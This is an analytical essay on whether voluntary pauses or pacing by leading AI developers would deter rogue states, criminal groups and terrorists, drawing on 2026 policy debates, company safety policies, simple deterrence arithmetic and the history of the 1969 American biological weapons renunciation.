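# Would Voluntary Restraint by Leading AI Developers Deter Rogue States and Criminal Groups?

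## What the question asks, and how restraint could reach those who did not agree to it

Voluntary restraint means choosing not to build, release, publish or sell something when no law or threat requires it. Governments have exercised it with biological weapons and nuclear technology, and in 2026 the heads of several leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies proposed it for their own work. Their proposals concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A pause would stop the training of more capable models, while pacing would slow it so that safety work could keep up.

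The usual objection is that careful developers would hold back while hostile governments and criminals carried on. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an essay in the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative American news site, concludes that "unilateral disarmament does not work". Its main evidence is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states renounced nuclear weapons. North Korea and Pakistan, it says, "were not deterred by the existence of a treaty". The essay adds that restraint in AI comes too late, since Chinese hackers have already used a freely downloadable model against Taiwanese government websites. It also argues that a sensible government would not give up its best cyber defences and trust others to punish the attackers.

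That argument combines two claims. The first is that outsiders would not choose to stop, and the North Korean bomb is fair evidence for it. The second is that whoever holds back must therefore lose ground. This does not follow, because an outsider that refuses to stop can still fall further behind if it was relying on those who stopped.

Researchers at the Internet Governance Project (2026) object on other grounds. They argue that a moratorium would need every government and every computer firm to comply, that each would have a strong incentive to defect, and that nobody could force a large and powerful state back into line even if inspectors caught it cheating. John Strand, who owns a security company, made a similar point in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, saying that slowing down makes sense only if you believe the other side will slow down too. Strand was thinking of the United States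 and China, and the researchers of large states generally. The argument changes when the holdout is a ransomware gang (criminals who lock a victim's files and demand payment). A gang is far too weak to resist a government, but it is hard to find, and it was not building a frontier model in the first place.

Supporters of a slowdown have two main replies. The first is that outsiders depend on what the leaders produce. A scholar of international relations, writing in The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026), borrows an image from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in which American AI is a speedboat towing Chinese AI on water-skis, so if the boat slows, the skier does too. The article also reports that Anthropic and Google, two of the leading developers, had detected operators from or linked to Russia and Iran, and in Google's case North Korea,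 using American models for hacking and other covert work. These operators are in effect customers, so the developers have some influence over what they can do.

The other reply is that restraint can be combined with enforcement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pairs his slowdown plan with strict limits on AI chip exports, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. He also hopes for agreements with authoritarian governments. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes these as ranging from a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, to a much harder "speed limit" on models that build improved versions of themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that some experts favor something like nuclear arms control, with verification on both sides.

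People who give this second reply accept that goodwill among careful developers binds nobody else, and perhaps not even those developers. In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on AI safety. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that nothing in the accord legally compels a signatory to change its behaviour. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) likewise holds that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

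### Who the outsiders are, and why China is a different case

An unaccountable actor is a state or group that laws, courts, customers and public opinion barely constrain. The term covers rogue states, criminal groups and terrorist groups.

"Rogue state" is a contested label for a government that openly defies non-proliferation rules and sanctions, as North Korea does. Which governments it covers changes with politics. In March 2026 the American strategist Matthew Kroenig wrote that Trump was "on the verge of eliminating the world's rogue states". The Atlantic Council's *Kroenig published in The Wall Street Journal on rogue states* (2026) reproduces that line under the headings of Cuba and Iran. A criminal group breaks the law for money, while a terrorist group uses violence against civilians for a political or religious end.

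These actors would want different things from AI. An extortion gang needs a cheap tool that works now, and probably doesn't need the best one. A terrorist group that hoped to make a pathogen would need help with one rare and difficult task. A state can take years to wait, spend money and steal what it needs.

Most of the 2026 argument is about China, but China belongs in another category because it is a rival power with regulated laboratories. It imposed its first major set of AI rules in 2021, according to The Conversation, and its UN representative called in September 2026 for a global governance framework based on consensus. It may still refuse a slowdown, since its foreign ministry answered the American companies' appeals with talk of "fearmongering". But a government that regulates its own firms can negotiate, sign an agreement, and open its data centres to inspectors in exchange for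 inspecting another country's. In Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter keeps proposing a mutual, enforceable agreement of this kind with China, while an opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause that the supporter never proposed. A criminal gang can't offer the same exchange, because it has no data centres to open and couldn't be trusted to keep an agreement.

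China does matter to the question as a supplier. Most of its leading AI companies let anyone download their best models for free, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The models a gang can get therefore depend on Chinese decisions as well as American ones.

### What a developer can withhold

A large AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns a request into an answer. During training, computers process enormous quantities of text and other data and adjust the weights a little at a time to improve the output. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts the price of a cutting-edge model in the billions of dollars and counts only five companies that have been able to spend that much. That price rules out criminal and terrorist groups training one themselves. A sanctioned state would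 need chips, electricity and engineers as well as the money.

Running a model, which engineers call inference, means using its finished weights to answer a request. Each answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the model. A pause on training would not affect inference, so criminals, like everyone else, could keep using today's chatbots.

Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can refuse a request or close an account. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, for instance to undo the training that makes it decline dangerous requests, and the publisher cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded.

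A developer can copy a stronger model without its weights by training a cheaper model on its outputs, which is called distillation. The copier gets the results of a long process of trial and error that the stronger model's owner paid for. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites an experiment with a small model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. Matching a frontier model takes far more material. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

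A developer who wants to hold something back therefore has a choice of what to hold back, and each choice leaves a different remainder.

| Form of restraint | What outsiders lose | What they may still get |
|---|---|---|
| Not training | The next, more capable model | Every model already on sale or already downloaded |
| Not releasing | Use of a finished model | The weights, through theft or a disloyal employee |
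| Not publishing | A written account of the method | Gossip, leaks, and whatever they work out alone |
| Not selling | Direct purchase of chips or access | Smuggled goods, resellers, other suppliers |

Anthropic restricted who could use Mythos, a model that could reportedly find and exploit thousands of unknown software flaws, rather than release it. The Atlantic Council's *Mythos, not the Iran war, is the most significant geopolitical warning* reports this and cites a senior American official's remark that OpenAI and Google were not far behind. A supplier regime is an agreement among producers of a sensitive technology on what they will not sell, and to whom.

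ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares two forms of restraint that would affect followers differently. If American companies accepted limits on computing power, or on the use of AI to automate research, they would give up part of their lead over China, though probably not all of it. If they kept building at full speed but held finished models back for longer, the real gap would probably hold and might even widen, because Chinese laboratories would have fewer new models to learn from. The analysis does not count delayed release as pacing, since capabilities inside the American companies would grow as fast as before.

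### Why restraint alone threatens nobody

Deterrence means making someone refrain from an act, either by punishment or by denial. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty afterwards, such as sanctions, prison or a military strike. It works only if the victim can identify the attacker and the attacker has something to lose. Deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed, and so hardly worth attempting. Software repairs, guarded laboratories and checks on buyers of dangerous materials work this way.

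A company that stops training a model does neither of these things. Delaying a product in San Francisco does not penalise North Korea or repair anyone's software. In the strict sense, restraint by itself deters no one, and the Free Beacon essay's doubts are justified. Its argument about defence deserves more attention, because denial in cyberspace depends partly on good AI tools, and a long pause could leave defenders without better ones. But defenders would keep the tools they already have, and attackers who depend on the same developers would also go without the improvements.

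Restraint can also help denial. If a developer withholds a powerful hacking model from the public but lends it to the people who maintain important software, they can repair the flaws before an attacker finds them. The repairs deter attackers, and withholding the model gives the maintainers time to make them.

### How it could still make a difference

One possibility is the example effect, in which others refrain because the leader's restraint changes what they think is acceptable or necessary. Restraint can make a weapon shameful, which matters to governments that care about their standing. It can also make the weapon less necessary, because a rival that has stopped building it is less frightening.

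Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a pause that would test the example effect. One leading laboratory announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, moves the staff to safety research and products, and resumes training if others do not pause in response. That condition partly answers the charge of unilateral disarmament. Irving acknowledges that the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what others were doing and why, which companies seldom do. His plan also concerns laboratories and countries that could pause. A criminal group that trains no models cannot follow the example, and the company could not judge from the group's behaviour whether the pause was working.

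The supply effect works whatever outsiders think of the leader's restraint, because it slows them by leaving them less to buy, copy or steal. It can be measured by follower lag, the time between a leader reaching a capability and a follower reaching it. ChinaTalk puts China six to seven months behind the United States, and estimates that the lag would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese laboratories could not learn from American ones. The estimate draws on work by IFP, an American think tank, which reasons that leading American laboratories have about sixteen times the computing power of their Chinese rivals. By IFP's reasoning, that alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, and distillation closes about half of it. ChinaTalk acknowledges that the evidence on distillation is scarce. Saif Khan, a Washington researcher quoted in Hindustan Times, also thinks the gap could almost double without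 distillation, though the article starts from a smaller gap of three to six months.

Those figures describe rich companies with their own chips and engineers, and they do not transfer to North Korea or to a gang. A gang should be more exposed in one respect, because it has no research of its own to fall back on and gets new capabilities only when somebody else releases, sells or loses them. It is less exposed in another, because it can keep using what it already has, so a supply effect can at most hold it at its present level.

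Much also depends on how many suppliers hold back together. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that when Washington restricted chip sales to China, "capability migrated rather than disappeared". Its second example is from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models and the company noted that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability at issue. If one developer withholds a model and another publishes an equivalent for free, outsiders are delayed by a few months at most.

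Restraint could also make matters worse by drawing attention to what is withheld. A developer that holds back a product usually explains why, and in doing so reveals that the product is possible and what it could do. Strand recalls the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1950 publicly described a cobalt bomb that might make the earth uninhabitable. Szilard wanted to show where nuclear weapons were leading, but his description was also available to people who might want to build such a bomb. How much harm a warning does presumably depends on what its audience already knew. By late 2026 few criminals needed to be told that AI can help with hacking, but they could learn something new from a warning that singled out one neglected pathogen.

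Three questions distinguish these effects, for a landmine ban as well as for an AI pause. The first is whether the outsiders chose to stop. If they did, that counts toward the example effect only if the leader's restraint contributed to their choice. The second is whether they were slowed compared with how fast they would have moved had the leader carried on, which nobody can observe directly. The third is whether they gained ground relative to everyone else, including defenders. A group can improve every year and still lose ground if others improve faster.

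The answer to the last question can also vary with the target. In Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), the economist Jason Furman compares frontier models to ever faster cars. Most drivers don't need the top speed, but in cybersecurity and espionage the second-best model may not be good enough. If he is right, a gang using last year's model could still successfully attack a dentist's office that has never updated its software, but might fail against a bank that defends itself with this year's model.

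## Why responsible developers comply and unaccountable actors do not

Courts and regulators can reach a large AI developer's offices, bank accounts and payroll. A ransomware gang hides its members' names and keeps its money where courts struggle to seize it. Both could profit from a more powerful model, but the developer could lose a great deal by acquiring one recklessly, while the gang would add little to the risks it already takes.

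### What a large developer stands to lose

Employees probably have the most direct influence over a developer, because few people can train a frontier model and most of them could take a job with a rival. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice once a few candidates have done this, and that customers and journalists sometimes exert similar pressure. He gives no figures, and he is defending his own company's strategy.

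In 2026, some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its staff signed a letter calling for coordination on pacing, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names OpenAI researcher Leo Gao among the signatories. Staff can also make a broken promise public. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, commits the company not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns.

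Anthropic faces financial pressure both for and against restraint. It raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, but Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) points out that public shareholders have no voice in running the company. Shareholders who object to a delay can still sell, yet WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the share price rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off training its next model by at least six weeks. One day's trading is weak evidence, but investors don't appear to have punished the delay. Anthropic's spending commitments, however, add pressure to keep going. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, uses the company's prospectus to count roughly $800 billion of commitments to pay for computing power, about six times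 its cash on hand. He also finds a claim there that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI helps to build better AI.

Developers also face legal penalties. Anthropic warned investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, though companies routinely list every risk they can think of. OpenAI has published a framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for makers of such models. Three percent of the $16.3 billion that Anthropic took in during the first half of 2026 is about $490 million.

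Governments can also block sales. Fortune reports that, besides suspending Anthropic's models under export controls, American officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of its GPT-5.6 model and split it into restricted tiers. This was compulsion rather than voluntary restraint, but the prospect of it gives companies a reason to be careful before officials step in.

These penalties have to outweigh what a developer could gain by skipping safety measures. OpenAI's new monitoring of its models increases the computing power needed for a training run by roughly 20%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A rival that skipped the monitoring could therefore do the same training with about a sixth less computing power.

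*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the same difficulty in promises the United States might make to rival states about how it would use very powerful AI. A public promise constrains whoever makes it, because breaking it damages their reputation. It reassures others only if that damage would outweigh what even an aggressive promiser expected to gain by breaking it. Patell and Guest worry that powerful AI could make the gain too large for reputational damage to outweigh, and that the people in charge may be replaced or change their minds. A company close to building a system that could do most office work would face a similar but smaller temptation to break its promises.

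### Promises with conditions attached

The companies' own safety policies allow for this temptation. Anthropic now promises less than it used to. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy contained a commitment to pause, and the 2024 version promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, separates what the company will do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

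An appendix sets out what it will do in particular situations. The last row below shows the situation that the appendix leaves out.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it commits to do |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model like its own | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
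| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can contain catastrophic risk | Match or exceed their level of safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has adopted a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A competitor is close behind and careless | No commitment to delay |

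The omitted situation may well be the usual one. Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence that nobody was about to catch up. The second commitment would also apply only if Anthropic had strong evidence about the safety of every relevant competitor, and the company admits that in many cases it won't know enough to tell which situation it is in.

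*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who takes "significant responsibility" for the change, says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The post also accepts that readers easily got the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause alone, and that Anthropic was to blame for this misunderstanding. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, keeps an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

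A company can still do more than its policy requires. In October 2026, Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus as ruling out unilateral pacing, except for letting independent evaluators work inside the company. A month later, Anthropic announced its six-week delay. Amodei still rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

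OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into High, which require safeguards before release, and Critical, which also require them during development. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another frontier developer has produced a system at one of these levels without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements for that capability, but only if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also admit the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to prove that they are stronger.

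The reasoning is based on marginal risk, the harm that one more dangerous product adds when another is already on sale. If criminals can already get the capability elsewhere, OpenAI's refusal protects fewer people. But a promise to stay safer than another developer is weak if that developer has hardly any safeguards, and OpenAI itself judges how much harm its change would add. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so the clause may be changed or removed.

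Anthropic's condition depends on how close its rivals are, and OpenAI's depends on what a rival has built or released. Neither condition concerns criminals or terrorists, so a gang that trains no models would not release either company from its commitments by refusing to stop. Anthropic's policy treats such groups as possible thieves and as customers who might misuse models, which makes its recommendations stricter. It recommends that at the highest capability levels developers protect their weights against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. Developers inside the regime would not need to treat one another as threats.

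Anthropic and OpenAI both want someone else to remove the dilemma. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of a slowdown or temporary pause, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, "not private companies acting alone" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* was proposing a starting point for shared safety standards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the companies' temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the frontier needed predictable pacing that others could verify.

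### What a gang, a state and a terrorist group weigh

A simple formula shows why the same pressures hardly touch a gang. It leaves out a lot, including how much people dislike risk, but it separates the things that restraint can change from the things that it can't:

**expected gain = (chance of success × take) − cost − (chance of punishment × penalty)**

Suppose, using invented figures, that a gang has a 10% chance of taking 1,000,000 from a victim. The attack costs 40,000 to mount, and the gang faces a 2% chance of a punishment it considers as bad as losing 1,000,000. The attack brings in 100,000 on average. Subtracting 40,000 in costs and 20,000 for the risk of punishment leaves an average gain of 40,000, so the gang attacks.

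Now suppose a better AI model would double the gang's chance of success to 20%, raising its expected gain from 40,000 to 140,000. If the developer withholds the model, the gang still attacks because it still expects a profit. A second gang has costs of 110,000, perhaps because it has to hire specialists. It would expect to gain 90,000 with the better model and lose 10,000 without it, so it stays out if the developer withholds the model.

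| Cost of an attack | Expected gain without the better model | Expected gain with it | Effect of withholding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | +40,000 | +140,000 | The gang attacks anyway, with half the chance of success |
| 90,000 | −10,000 | +90,000 | The gang stays out |
| 190,000 | −110,000 | −10,000 | The gang would have stayed out anyway |

On these numbers, withholding the model changes the decision only of gangs whose costs lie between 80,000 and 180,000, because those with lower costs go ahead anyway and those with higher costs never start. How much crime the developer prevents depends largely on how many gangs fall in that range, which the formula doesn't show. Withholding the model also prevents some harm by gangs that go ahead. In a hundred attempts, the cheaper gang would succeed about ten times, instead of about twenty with the better model.

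The example also shows how a stronger model weakens deterrence by punishment. Without the model, police could make the cheaper gang's attacks unprofitable by raising the chance of punishment from 2% to just over 6%. With it, they would have to raise that chance to more than 16%. Police do sometimes arrest ransomware gangs and seize their servers, but multiplying the risk by eight is much harder than multiplying it by three. Defenders face a similar problem, because they would have to push the gang's chance of success below 6% in either case, and the better model raises its initial chance from 10% to 20%.

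All of this assumes the gang has no substitute. An equally good model from another company would restore the chance of success to 20%. A model that did the work of the hired specialists would also lower the cost and bring more gangs into the business.

Punishment should deter a rogue state only if an attack would add to it, and a country already under heavy sanctions may have little trade left to lose. Suppose a state is considering the 90,000 attack without the better model, and its enemies have already imposed every penalty they are willing to. The 20,000 for punishment drops out, which turns a loss of 10,000 into a gain of 10,000, so the state attacks even though the gang would not. The state may also value stolen money above its face value if sanctions block other ways of earning foreign currency, and it will accept large costs for a weapon that it thinks will keep the regime in power.

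It is still possible to deter such a state. Its enemies may have no sanctions left to impose, but they can still use military force, so a government that wants to survive has good reason to avoid a mass killing that would start a war, even if it is reckless about theft.

A terrorist group mostly wants fear, attention or deaths rather than money. The threat of prison may not deter someone who expects to die in the attack, and a violent response can even help the group recruit. A low chance of success is more likely to deter it. A group that wants to use a pathogen may get only one attempt, and will compare it with a bomb or a gun, which it already knows how to use. If the pathogen has almost no chance of working, even a fanatic has a reason to choose the bomb. Withholding a model that would help with the difficult step could therefore matter more for a terrorist group than for a gang, although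 it would not reduce the group's wish to kill. Some groups also worry about what their supporters will tolerate.

A careful company's restraint affects these calculations only through the supply effect, by changing the chance of success and the cost, and not by setting a good example.

### Who signs, and whether signing changes anything

Even if every careful developer signed an agreement to withhold such models and kept it, the agreement might not be a success. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this point about treaties in 1996. They accepted that governments generally comply with the treaties they sign, but argued that this was largely because governments prefer treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. They called a treaty deep if it moves its members a long way from what they would have done without it. Members have a reason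 to cheat on deep treaties, so those need enforcement, but compliance with shallow treaties can be excellent without it.

Measuring the effect of a voluntary pledge involves a selection problem, because companies choose whether to sign. If eight of ten companies sign a pledge and all eight keep it, compliance among the signatories is perfect. But if seven of the eight would have behaved the same way without the pledge, it changed the behaviour of only one company, and the two that worried everyone have not signed. To measure the effect of an agreement, a researcher has to estimate what its members would have done without it.

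Anthropic's appendix contains both kinds of promise. The company promises to try to match safeguards that a rival has already adopted, at similar or lower cost, which requires little of it. It also promises to hold back while it has a clear lead. This is more demanding because Anthropic would lose sales and perhaps the lead, and the company limited the promise to a situation that seldom arises.

Other scholars reply that agreements also change the people who sign them. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in 1993 that governments often break treaties through confusion or lack of means, and that reporting, advice and routine contact bring them back into compliance. Governments appoint officials to carry out a treaty, and critics at home can quote its text. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain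 foreign payments restricted them less. Jana von Stein answered in 2005 that much of the difference came from which governments chose to accept the rule. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared governments that had been similar beforehand and still found an effect. Researchers have had much the same dispute about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The selection problem weakens the example effect most, because the outsiders never sign. It matters less for the supply effect, which works by changing what members do. A company with no intention of attacking anybody might still sell a powerful model to a careless reseller. An agreement that stops that sale leaves outsiders with less access to powerful models.

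### When the least careful actor sets the level

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described a low, round island divided into wedge-shaped plots, where each owner builds the sea wall along their own shore. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch and floods everyone, so one owner who neglects their stretch can undo the work of all the others. Economists call this kind of protection a weakest-link good. Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applies the idea to smallpox, which remained a threat to every country until the last infected country eliminated it.

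Anthropic used a version of this argument to justify loosening its policy. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The weakest-link picture fits misuse by criminals fairly well. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three models can all help with a particular attack, and they refuse 99%, 95% and 10% of such requests. A gang that can choose freely uses the third, so it makes no difference to the gang if the first developer raises its figure to 99.9%. But if the third model isn't good enough for the attack, the gang's best option is the model that refuses 95% of the time. A careless developer therefore weakens protection only for the tasks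 its model can do. When leaders hold back a new capability, there may be no weak link for that capability until a careless follower catches up, and the follower lag determines how long that takes.

The landowners on Hirshleifer's island have a reason to cooperate because they all want to stay dry. If the neighbours have built their walls two metres high, each owner has a reason to do the same, since nobody can enjoy the protection while skipping the work. Anthropic's promise to match competitors that have strong safety measures follows the same logic, and it could hold among developers that all fear a catastrophe. Barrett's smallpox case shows that richer countries can pay when the weakest link is willing but poor. Neither matching nor payment helps with a criminal group that profits from the harm. Paying it to stop would reward extortion, so the others have to keep the tools away from it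 or build defences that don't need its cooperation.

Some defences work the opposite way, with the most successful effort setting the level of protection for everyone. Hirshleifer called this structure best-shot. If one laboratory's model finds a flaw in widely used software and the maintainers publish a fix, everyone who installs it is safer, even if other laboratories are careless.

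## Biological weapons after the American renunciation of 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. No treaty required this, and he did not wait for a Soviet promise in return. Few leading powers have given up a type of weapon so openly on their own, and there are more than fifty years of evidence on how others behaved afterwards.

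Biological weapons were fairly easy for the United States to give up. Nixon ordered a review of the chemical and biological programmes soon after taking office. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969), he complained that there had been no such review for over 15 years and that the programmes "lacked definition and direction". His advisers doubted that biological weapons had much military value. An infection takes days to disable an army, depends on the weather and may reach the attacker's own side. The United States could also threaten nuclear retaliation against anyone who used disease against it. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said in private that he would answer a germ attack with a nuclear one, so he was still relying on deterrence by punishment.

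In arguing for renunciation, Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, warned that poorer countries could learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Politics mattered too, because the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had made chemical and biological warfare unpopular. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) presented his decisions as "major initiatives in the disarmament field" and hoped the Senate would support them. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. The army had destroyed its stocks by 1973.

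### A treaty without inspectors

The State Department's Office of the Historian describes Nixon's announcement as preparation for Senate approval of two agreements: the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and a new United Nations convention against biological weapons. The Senate approved both in December 1974, after Nixon had resigned.

Britain, which had abandoned its own offensive work in the 1950s, had already drafted a convention, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a weaker one. CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, notes that their text left out the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile biological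 weapons. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Stopping first may have weakened the American position in these negotiations. The United States had already given up its weapons, so it had little left to trade for inspections, which the Soviet Union disliked in any arms agreement. But American officials saw so little value in the weapons that they seem to have preferred an unverifiable promise to no promise at all. Governments tried to add an inspection system to the treaty in the 1990s, but the effort collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

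### The Soviet expansion

The Soviet programme dated from the 1920s, so American restraint did not start it. But at the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved what CISSM calls a massive expansion. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make civilian medicines. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, which worked under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture.

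The fullest account of the Soviet programme is a 900-page book that Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas published in 2012 after interviewing about a dozen of the scientists involved. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, summarises their findings and calls the programme by far the largest and most sophisticated that any nation has attempted. Soviet scientists took up genetic engineering after 1972, whereas other countries' weapons scientists had relied on traditional microbiology.

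Western governments learned little about the Soviet biological weapons program for years. Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe American intelligence in the 1970s as "meager and often of dubious value". In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and no foreign inspector had the right to visit the plant.

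Insiders who left the country exposed the secret programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Documents in History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show that Soviet leaders spent 1990 debating the cover-up and rebuffing British and American protests. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted that year that the programme had existed. Russia has since returned to denying it.

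### Why the Soviet Union carried on

Soviet leaders had two years to consider the American renunciation, and then they expanded their own biological weapons program. Their reasons matter for judging other cases because some could undermine any act of restraint, while others were specific to this case.

Alibek explained in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe the Americans had stopped, and assumed they had only hidden the work better. This is plausible, since the Soviet Union was itself hiding such work. But Alibek joined Biopreparat in 1975, so his memoir is better evidence of what its staff believed than of what the leadership thought in 1971. The belief was also convenient, because people can work on a terrible weapon with an easier conscience if they think the enemy already has one.

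American intelligence had encouraged the suspicion in the late 1960s by feeding the Soviet Union false information which implied that the US had a secret biological weapons programme. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether the deceivers had been too clever, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the operation "a horrendous mistake". The two say that it may have reinforced a belief Soviet officials already held, and that this belief gave the Soviet programme impetus. If they are right, the Soviet build-up is a poor test of honest restraint, because Washington's secret messages contradicted its public ones.

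A programme of this size also had people whose careers depended on it. CISSM credits a small group of scientists with much of the work of keeping it going. Stalin had let the agronomist Trofim Lysenko suppress genetics, and by 1970 Soviet molecular biologists were far behind their Western colleagues. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, won money for modern laboratories by telling the leadership what the new biology could do for weapons. On this account the American decision hardly mattered, because the scientists wanted funds, the generals wanted new weapons, and secrecy protected both from questions about what the weapons were for.

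Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not determine why the Soviet Union continued its biological weapons programme, or whom it meant to attack and in what circumstances. The proposed motives are compatible, but institutional interest probably mattered most. Fear of a hidden American programme should have faded as relations improved in the late 1980s, yet the work continued into the 1990s, even after the Soviet Union dissolved.

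The end of the American programme helped the Soviet one in one respect, reversing the supply effect. Partly because the United States had stopped making the weapons, it stopped guarding what it knew about them, and in the 1970s it declassified a large number of its old documents. Soviet engineers appear to have used these documents, since one of their weapons closely resembled a design in them. American officials began reclassifying documents in 2001, but by then they could not recall the copies.

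### The scientists' moratorium of 1974

While Biopreparat was growing, Western biologists organised a pause of their own. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined together from different organisms. They wanted time to assess the hazards. Laboratories almost everywhere appear to have complied. The pause lasted about seven months, until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with graded safety rules.

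The moratorium suited the people it was addressed to, who feared accidents, published under their own names, and mostly lived on public grants. A secret laboratory that wanted dangerous organisms had none of those reasons to wait, and there is no sign that Soviet weapons scientists waited.

There is also no sign that the Soviet Union gained from the pause. Seven months was too short for a country so far behind to take the lead. Soviet biologists also learned many of the new techniques from Western journals, so a delay in Western research probably delayed them a little too.

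### Iraq and the count of state programmes

Iraq signed the convention in 1972 and began a secret weapons programme in 1974. Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, reports that Iraq concealed the work for years, even as production began, and that it produced and stockpiled large quantities of biological weapons between 1988 and 1991. Nothing suggests that Iraq's rulers considered the American example.

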